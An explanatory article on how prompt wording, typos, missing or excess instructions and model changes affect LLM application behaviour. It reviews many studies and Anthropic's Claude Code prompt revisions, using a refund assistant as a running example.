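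The versions must also mean the same thing, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Romanou and colleagues used a model to check 2,400 altered questions, and it found only five in which the change had affected information needed for the answer. Other rewordings are less clearly equivalent. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", but auscultation is listening to the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument used to do it. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent a creature and are scored on how far it departs from familiar ones. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.2 to 8.0 across six wordings, but some of them replaced "creature" with "organism" or "living being", which could reasonably lead a model to invent something stranger.

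### Early results and the scoring objection

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts, as Sadrieh reports in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions. The paraphrases changed the models' scores and rankings. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the largest Llama 2 chat model.

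Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from how the answers were scored. One common method picks the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores what the model writes. Another searches the reply for an answer in a fixed format, so it may mark a correct answer as wrong if a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B".

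They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the rigid method, and the standard deviation across templates was 28 points. When a model judge compared each answer's meaning with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The judge isn't essential, since on maths problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results that were about as stable.

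This is strong evidence that early studies exaggerated how much wording changes average accuracy, but weaker evidence about individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the grade was the same under every template. They take this as further evidence of stability, but the other 27% had both right and wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Some of those changes may have been run-to-run variation, but rigid scoring can't explain them, because people did the grading.

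Replacing a rigid program with a model judge can also add sensitivity to wording, because the judge has a prompt too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between verdicts when the judge's instructions were reworded. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for two newer judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-27B. Their agreement with human graders, measured by kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect), didn't change significantly between prompts. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because some of Qwen's individual verdicts must have changed. Its verdicts under alternative prompts had a kappa of only 0.81 to 0.87 with those under the original prompt.

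### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured these reversals directly. They paraphrased factual questions and maths problems, discarded paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and ran 13 models with random sampling turned off. Their scoring accepted differently phrased answers and treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested:

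| Questions | Accuracy, original wording | Change when taking the most common result | Original result differs from the most common one | More than one result across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | −1.2 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
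| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | −3.5 points | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed across wordings, but the result changed for almost 14% of the questions. Some of these changes involved declining to answer, which counted as a separate result from right or wrong. On GSM8K, the model got 94% of the original questions right, but about one question in seven had more than one result across wordings. The study's most striking figure, that the result changed for up to 23% of questions, comes from Qwen 3 models with under two billion parameters, which are far smaller than anything a shop would be likely to use.

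These reversals mostly cancel out because no wording is best for every question. Sadrieh trained and tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. The prompt with the highest average score may therefore still do worse than another prompt on many requests.

Several studies of newer models found little or no average change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tried three prompts on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test: no added instructions, an expert persona and a constrained format. Accuracy varied by no more than two points across the prompts for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 got about 98% right with each prompt, so at most about 4% of its answers could have switched between right and wrong between any two prompts.

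*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that paraphrasing 262 questions about what to deal with first produced no reliable average change in four models. Such questions have no ceiling like the one in the law test, so the average could stay stable even if many individual answers changed.

Rewording most often reverses a model's answers where the model is moderately accurate. Faghih and colleagues compared standard accuracy with the share of questions a model got right in every wording, and found the widest gap for models in the middle of the accuracy range. The refund assistant will probably treat a return on day 10 the same way however the customer describes it, so a return with two orders and a disputed delivery date is a better test case.

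### Changing the wording of the developer's instructions

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer in an exact number of words and used a program to count them, which leaves little room for the scoring objection. They used 100 short questions, with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and each model answered each version three times. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

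Nine of the models took part in a comparison of four wordings, shown here with a target of eight:

| Instruction | Answers with exactly eight words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 33.8% |

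The percentages are for all four targets together. The third instruction contains no negative, yet it did almost as badly as the fourth. Following the common advice to tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid therefore explains only part of the difference. "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" is clumsy and doubly negative, but in a larger comparison it did as well as the plain instruction. Chance can't explain drops of 20 points, because a second run of the plain instruction came within half a point of the first.

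Wording also changed which model looked best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first out of 11 with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except eight". A developer who chose a model by testing one phrasing could have chosen a different model by testing another.

These results overstate the problem for many applications. Models are poor at counting words as they write, which is why even the plain instruction failed almost half the time. Zhan and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, and their program counted headings, so an eight-word answer under a title would fail. Wording also affected whether models returned strictly valid JSON, but the pattern was different, so the best phrasing for one requirement may not suit another. Wording matters much less for JSON if the shop uses a feature that enforces the format.

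Rewording a policy can also change a model's decisions, and the size of the change can vary widely between models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) had small models decide whether messages broke a content policy. On one set of messages, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless ones under the original instructions and 49% under a paraphrase. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose only from 21% to 24%.

Some recent models are also sensitive to a prompt's format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all of them. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with a standard prompt that included worked examples, and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt that left them out. The correct answer was "yes" in about 50% of cases. Removing examples is more than a rewording, but both prompts asked the same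 question.

Sensitivity to a prompt's phrasing matters mainly when somebody edits the prompt, because customers only encounter the phrasing the application uses. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that edits that change only the wording were common in the public projects they studied. A developer may see little reason to rerun tests after such an edit.

### Typos, dictation and other changes to the input

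Customers reword requests all the time, so a developer can't avoid sensitivity to their wording by settling on one version. Romanou and colleagues studied this on a large scale by altering the questions in eight well-known benchmarks. They made four kinds of change:

- word-level changes, such as typos, stray spaces, split or merged words and missing small words like "the"
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt
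- added text, such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases that replace words, rearrange sentences or both

The next table shows how many points of accuracy three models lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful change of its kind.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
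| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost unaffected by paraphrasing. GPT-5 lost several points, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, so it had little chance to work out what a garbled question meant, and they caution that its results are a lower bound on its ability. But more reasoning might not help much. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better.

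The word-level changes were severe, with the typo program altering about half the words in a question by default. Few customers make that many typos. These typos lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 4.3. Claude did worst on questions with runs of extra spaces.

The scoring objection probably applies to the largest drop in the table. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. When that prompt also included worked examples, the model's accuracy was 10.7%, much lower than guessing would achieve. This suggests that it often failed to put its answer inside the tag that the scoring program reads. That is still a failure if other software has to read the reply, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the question.

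Adding a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in results for most of these models, and for more than a quarter for the commercial models. Each question ran only once in each version, so these shares include some run-to-run variation and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

When the researchers split words in the description of a function, models sometimes copied the broken names into their code, producing lines like "return numbe r". Qwen 32B's success rate on programming tasks fell from 37% to under 1% with word-level changes, although the logic of the code was often right.

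Studies of milder typos disagree about how much harm the typos do. In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), neighbouring-key typos in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% on four kinds of question, with 100 cases of each. With high reasoning effort, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Hu and colleagues found a loss of only about three points from the same kind of typo on much weaker models, and report that letting a model think recovered almost all of that loss.

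The treatment of numbers may explain part of this disagreement. Hu and colleagues left numbers unchanged so that the correct answer would stay the same, while Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers were the main source of failures on maths problems. If a typo turns 12 eggs into 13, reasoning cannot recover the original answer. A typo in an order number or a date would cause the same problem for the refund assistant, which should then ask the customer.

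According to both studies, typos do harm by breaking up tokens. A model may process a familiar word as one token but split a misspelled one into several unusual pieces. Extra words such as "um" leave the original tokens intact. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words had a typo, then fell quickly. Three typos per word in a fifth of the words did about twice as much harm as one typo per word in half of them, because a word with three errors is often unreadable.

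Dictated messages reduced accuracy more than typed ones. Speech tools now often use a model to tidy up what the user said, and the most aggressive tidying, which compresses the request, lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 26 points. Much of that drop may come from lost information. Across all the benchmarks, compression reduced accuracy by 24% in relative terms, but by 15% when Hu and colleagues counted only questions that a model classified as still the same. Dictation made no more difference than typing on multiple-choice questions, where the model could pick from the listed answers.

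Prompt programs are often used to sort messages by topic or purpose, and models differ greatly in how well they do this when messages contain typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Among the 28 that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered scores by 1.3 to 26 points. Qwen2 7B had the best score on clean text, but its score fell nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5 7B's, so a developer who tested only clean text might have picked the wrong model. The study used only one random set of typos, so the figures could change with another.

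Even a small loss of accuracy can matter if an application relies on a model's stated confidence. Suppose the refund shop lets the assistant act alone when its confidence is above a threshold, set so that 95% of these automatic decisions are right on clean text, and sends other requests to a person. In a similar test, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that typos and other noise lowered the average accuracy of one model, Jev 1.13, by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. But on the noisy messages, every system tested got fewer than 95% of its automatic decisions right, because some of the new mistakes had confidence above the threshold and so nobody would have checked them.

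Evidence on reworded medical questions is more worrying but also weaker. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models on exam questions and reports that they mostly coped with synonyms but often failed when sentences were rearranged. One prompt was about a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and a barrel chest, and specified JSON output with the fields "answer" and "explanation". When some words were changed, the model still gave the correct diagnosis but renamed the "answer" field "My answer is". When the sentence structure was changed, it gave a wrong diagnosis. The renamed field would break the refund shop's payment system as surely as a wrong decision would. But the models are several generations old, and if other replacements were as loose as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", some of the apparent sensitivity came from changes in the questions' meaning.

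Irrelevant details can also make models perform worse. Alkaeed cites an earlier study by Bolton and colleagues in which adding distracting sentences cut performance by 20% for a small Llama 2 model and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. A customer adds the same kind of detail by describing a ruined birthday party before mentioning the cracked blender.

### Making models less sensitive to wording

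Larger models seem to be less sensitive, though the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open-weight models and found that size, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt all reduced sensitivity. Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, and that reasoning before answering helped. In the older Llama 2 family, however, the spread across prompts was slightly wider for the largest model than for the smallest. Romanou and colleagues found that the commercial models' losses were comparable to those of the open-weight models.

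Sadrieh tried to remove a model's sensitivity to phrasing through training. The obvious way to do this is to train the model on many phrasings of each instruction. Each phrasing produces a gradient, a list of how far to raise or lower each of the model's parameters, and ordinary training averages these lists. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings gave adjustments in opposite directions, so averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

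One of Sadrieh's two remedies, Prompt-TIES, adapts an existing method for combining models. The method discards the smallest adjustments to the models' parameters, finds the prevailing direction of adjustment for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. When training could change all of a model's parameters, the two remedies nearly halved the variation between phrasings for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Simply adding more phrasings raised average accuracy the most but didn't reliably make individual answers more consistent.

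A company that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can ask the model to rephrase each request several times before answering. Faghih and colleagues tried this on factual questions, and six of seven models gave more correct answers. For most of them, the main effect was that they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-4.1 did better, with correct answers rising by 2.4 percentage points and wrong answers by only 0.2.

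## Missing instructions and added instructions

The refund assistant's 30-day rule doesn't specify whether to count from the order or the delivery. Rewording the rule won't fix this unless the developer adds the missing information. But each added instruction is another one the model can fail to follow, and it can change how well the model follows the others.

### How models fill the gaps

Developers easily leave requirements out of a prompt, because a quick trial may not reveal that anything is missing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose prompt asks for a friendly tone and forbids bookings but never mentions visas. A developer who tries it only on domestic trips will see nothing wrong. A quick trial can also miss violations that are rare but serious, such as suggesting a dangerous activity, or that are hard to spot by reading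 the output, such as suggesting sights that are far apart.

To find out how models handle such gaps, Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts. A model generated the rest by listing likely failures or criticising real outputs. The researchers kept every requirement that at least one of three people marked as important.

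Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a model judge then checked the outputs against all 20. On a sample, the model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024 and early 2025, now several generations old. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1%. But in 41.1% of the combinations of one requirement, one prompt and one model, outputs met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

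Models were best at guessing requirements about format, which they met reliably in 70.7% of cases. They did worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about bad weather, meeting these reliably in 22.9% of cases. The true figure is probably even lower, because the judges passed any output to which the requirement didn't apply.

Developers seem to state requirements that models would meet anyway and leave out conditional ones. Only three of the 21 requirements from published prompts were conditional, and models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from those prompts without being told to. The refund shop's developer might tell the assistant to be polite, which it would have been anyway, but forget to say that refunds for gift card purchases should go back on the card.

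A requirement that a model meets by default is also less dependable than a stated one. The rate at which outputs met unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as the rate for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. After an update, the rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to produce text that was easy to skim. Falls this large were uncommon even for unstated requirements, but a developer is unlikely to notice one when nobody wrote the requirement down.

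Rerunning a prompt won't reliably reveal that instructions are missing. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each of a set of short coding tasks whose descriptions lacked details. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, all ten programs behaved the same way, so comparing them would not have revealed that details were missing.

### Stating everything

Adding missing requirements to a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7% of the time on average. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

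Longer lists of requirements would be less likely to be met in full even if the requirements never affected each other. If each of 19 requirements holds 98.7% of the time, independently of the rest, all 19 hold together 78% of the time. At 85.0% each, they hold together about 5% of the time.

A few requirements conflicted directly. For example, a ban on Markdown, the simple markup used for headings and bullet points, makes it difficult to write a product description that is easy to skim. Compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples to explain code fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. There may also have been too little space to meet every requirement, since the list for that task capped explanations at 500 words while asking for a step-by-step account,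 edge cases, possible applications and much else.

Yang and colleagues then tried to repair the 19-requirement prompts with prompt optimisers. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt without running it. COPRO, an existing research tool, tries new versions and keeps the ones that a model judge scores highest on a scale from 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues also built two alternatives that use the separate checks for all 20 requirements. The first, COPRO-R, works like COPRO but scores each version by the average result of those checks. The second, a Bayesian search, uses the results so far to choose which combination of requirements to include in the next prompt. Its score still counts whether the outputs meet the requirements it leaves out.

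The table shows how often Llama 3.3's outputs met the requirements on held-out examples:

| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 315 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 279 |
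| Bayesian search | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 168 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian search 3.8, though neither gained as much as one point on travel advice. The Bayesian search used prompts about half as long, because it could drop requirements that the model met anyway. Both methods need a check for every requirement, which most developers lack.

### How many instructions newer models can follow

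*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known test of instruction overload. A model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, which ranges from 10 to 500 words long. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises the three forms the decline took. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o declined exponentially, losing the most accuracy early on. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially in lists of 150 to 200 words.

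Newer models do better than these results suggest. Arize, a company that sells evaluation tools, reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. On a list of 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99% and Claude Opus 4.7 about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words on a list of 2,000.

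Arize takes this as evidence that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but cautions that including required words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. It is an easy proxy because the model can put a required word anywhere, and including one word rarely prevents it from including another.

Tests with more varied rules give much lower limits. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules fixed the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule at all:

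| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% | 45.0% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the gap between these results and Arize's comes from the scoring. Arize counted the share of words that a model included, whereas an essay failed Eliav's test if it had one mistake. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time. Which score matters depends on the application. A summary that omits one of 20 requested topics is still useful, but a refund reply that meets every requirement except the deadline has failed.

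Presenting the rules differently didn't remove the limit. Eliav tried Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's average compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time, checking every answer by program. GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of satisfying all the constraints fell below 50% at seven. For 12 of the 15 models, it did so at three or fewer. Averaged over all the models, the pass rate for a single constraint followed a simple formula, where k is the number of constraints in the prompt:

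pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight constraints, the average model therefore met each one about 41% of the time. It met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

These limits don't transfer directly to a refund prompt. Vasileva's constraints included writing without a particular letter and keeping every word under a certain length, which are hard even alone, as the 72.0% shows. Some models also lost marks for leaving their answers outside the required tags, because the program then scored the whole response, including any stray reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the tags only 47% of the time.

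The way the failures combined is more likely to carry over. The failures were nearly independent, so a model that broke one constraint was only slightly more likely to break another. No way of choosing or grouping the constraints would have prevented the decline. Asking the model to plan first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or taking the best of five attempts allowed only one or two more constraints. Vasileva concludes that the only thing that will help is getting models to follow each constraint more reliably.

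In the main measurements, Vasileva used only combinations of constraints that a single answer could satisfy. Real prompts are not filtered this way, and they are often long. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model in that study completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, though the models tested are now more than a year old.

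### Instructions that contradict each other

*Arbiter* (2026) examined the system prompts of three major coding agents and labelled 21 patterns in which instructions interfered with each other. In one example, a section of the prompt instructs the model to "always" use a to-do tool, and another section instructs it to "NEVER" use it. The model resolves such a conflict without reporting an error, so the developer may never learn of it.

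Developers also write instruction files for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and keep them with a project's code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) searched such files automatically for contradictions and flagged 28 cases, 16 of which were confirmed by a manual check. In one file, consecutive sections specified different folders for new components.

An instruction can also become wrong when circumstances change. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents followed an outdated file even when they recognised that the code contradicted it. The paper separates rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages". An agent should follow the rules but check the descriptions against the code.

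The refund shop could easily create such a contradiction. If it extends the return period to 60 days and updates the policy, the fourth line of the prompt will still forbid refunds after 30 days. The assistant might then follow either rule, and it could refuse a refund to a customer on day 45 because nobody remembered to change that line.

### One line in Claude Code's prompt

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a single added instruction had made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic explains how this happened in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

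Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that wrote a lot of text. Anthropic believed this made the model better at hard problems, but it also used more tokens. A few weeks before the release, developers started adjusting Claude Code for the model. They added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, "unless the task requires more detail".

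Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regression in its evaluations. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

By then, Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that had begun in early March. Two other changes had caused problems: the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had made the agent discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic had dealt with both by April 10. The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

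In this investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, four days after releasing it.

The instruction was meant to shorten the text, and a test of that would probably have shown it working. But it harmed the quality of the code, which the instruction didn't cover. Similarly, the refund developer's fifth line made the message friendlier but also emptied the "clause" field.

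The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Reliably detecting a three-point drop can take from a few hundred to nearly two thousand cases, and Anthropic doesn't say how many the evaluation contained. Nor does it say how many other evaluations showed no drop. A company that runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to drop by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says that the line did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might be harmless in a different prompt.

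InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) blames an evaluation suite that was too narrow. It also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after April 20. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line with the word limits, so Anthropic could have removed that line and left other instructions to be brief.

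Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. If a change could make the agent less capable, Anthropic will release it gradually and allow more time for problems to appear. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code.

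### Rules that help one task and hurt another

Sensible general advice can also do harm. Commey tested additions to a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One task was to extract information as JSON. Another was to answer questions from supplied text, citing the source. Commey compared a minimal prompt with several longer ones. The first appended generic rules to the user's message. Another used a full "improved" system prompt with stricter demands about the output. A third gave general guidance that told the model to keep to the task's own requirements, such as returning only JSON. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed:

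| Model and task | Minimal prompt | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |

The generic rules cut Qwen's passes on cited answers from 26 to 9 but raised its passes on extraction from 4 to 22. They also slightly improved Llama's cited answers. A developer who tested only extraction, or only Llama, would have considered the rules an improvement.

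The stricter prompts helped extraction so much partly because the minimal prompt was a poor starting point. It often produced JSON surrounded by explanations or formatting marks, which failed the test even when the data were accurate. Both models gave fewer cited answers with the added guidance, even though it was written to avoid conflict, so checking a new instruction for contradictions isn't enough to show that it is safe.

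Commey ran each case once on compressed versions of the models, and generated many of the cases from templates. The program checked for citation marks and expected terms, but did not check whether the source supported each claim. The changes of three cases in Llama's results could easily be chance. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, but current commercial models may react differently to the same rules.

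Adding instructions can also achieve very little. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. The files made the agents take more steps and cost more. Developer-written files slightly raised the success rate and model-written files slightly lowered it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and explore more of the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit to correctness, but it covered only three projects, so it could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points.

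### Shortening prompts for newer models

Removing instructions may help if added ones can do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations.

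Many of the old rules had prevented an earlier model's worst mistakes but were wrong in some situations. One was to write no comments in code by default, which is bad advice for a complicated function or for a user who wants comments. The new prompt instructs the agent to match the style of the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. It deliberately leaves the standard unspecified and relies on the model to find it in the code.

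The old instructions also conflicted with each other. In records of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason more to do so.

Anthropic moved the system prompt's instructions on code review and verification into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and put advice about tools into the tools' own descriptions. The system prompt therefore became 80% shorter, but the total number of instructions fell by less. Anthropic reported "no measurable loss" but published no scores, and the claim covers only what its evaluations measure. Those evaluations had missed the effect of the word limits for weeks that spring, although Anthropic has since broadened them.

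The cloud provider Upsun also cut about 80% of its code-review agent's system prompt after reading Anthropic's post, and replaced four specialised sub-agents with a single reviewer. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports that quality stayed the same on Claude Opus 5 and the cost per review fell by more than half.

Upsun's evaluation set had only 25 cases, so it could have missed even a fairly large decline. The shorter prompt also failed some cases that the old one had passed. Upsun judged five of these failures to be false alarms, because the old prompt had passed those cases only when a phrase happened to match, and removed them from the set. Upsun may well have been right, since developers had been editing the old prompt to pass these cases. But removing failures after seeing which prompt they count against favours the new prompt, so a fresh set of cases would have been a fairer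 test.

Another Upsun agent provides a clearer case for deleting instructions. It was supposed to report performance problems but kept failing to report one it had found, because of a narrow rule that somebody had added for an unrelated situation and never removed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result. It warns that instructions carried over from older models often prescribe the process in too much detail, which can make answers mechanical. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports 54 cases in which a less specific description of a programming problem turned Claude Sonnet 4's wrong solution into a correct one. That count leaves out any cases in which a correct solution became wrong.

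This advice is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found on much older models, which met most of the requirements from published prompts even when the requirements were left unstated. A stronger model probably needs fewer instructions, especially about how to do the work, but it still can't supply facts missing from its input, such as a shop's rule about gift cards. Because performance on unstated requirements is the most likely to drop when the model changes, Yang and colleagues recommend checking every requirement regularly, whether or not the prompt states it, so a developer who deletes an instruction should keep its test.

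The refund shop could start with its fourth line, "Never promise a refund after 30 days." If clause 4.2 of the policy counts 30 days from delivery, this line is a vaguer copy of a rule the model already receives with every request, and deleting it might stop the assistant from counting from the order date. But the developer added the line because the assistant had approved a refund for a toaster bought 40 days earlier, even though the request included the same policy. A newer model may no longer make that mistake. The developer can find out by running the toaster request several times without the line, along with the request about the kettle that arrived 28 days ago.

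## Changing the model under an unchanged prompt

The refund assistant's behaviour can change even if nobody edits its prompt, because the model that runs the prompt can change. This happens in four ways:

- An alias moves. An alias is a model name without a date, such as gpt-5, and the provider can point it at a newer snapshot without any change to the application's code.
- The developer upgrades to a newer model, perhaps for better results or a lower price.
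- The provider retires the snapshot, and every request to it fails.
- The developer changes supplier, for instance because the current one doesn't offer its model in a country where the application has customers.

A provider can change the model behind an alias without the developer noticing. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) note in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that OpenAI had updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023, and that developers could not see the change.

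### What pinning a snapshot fixes

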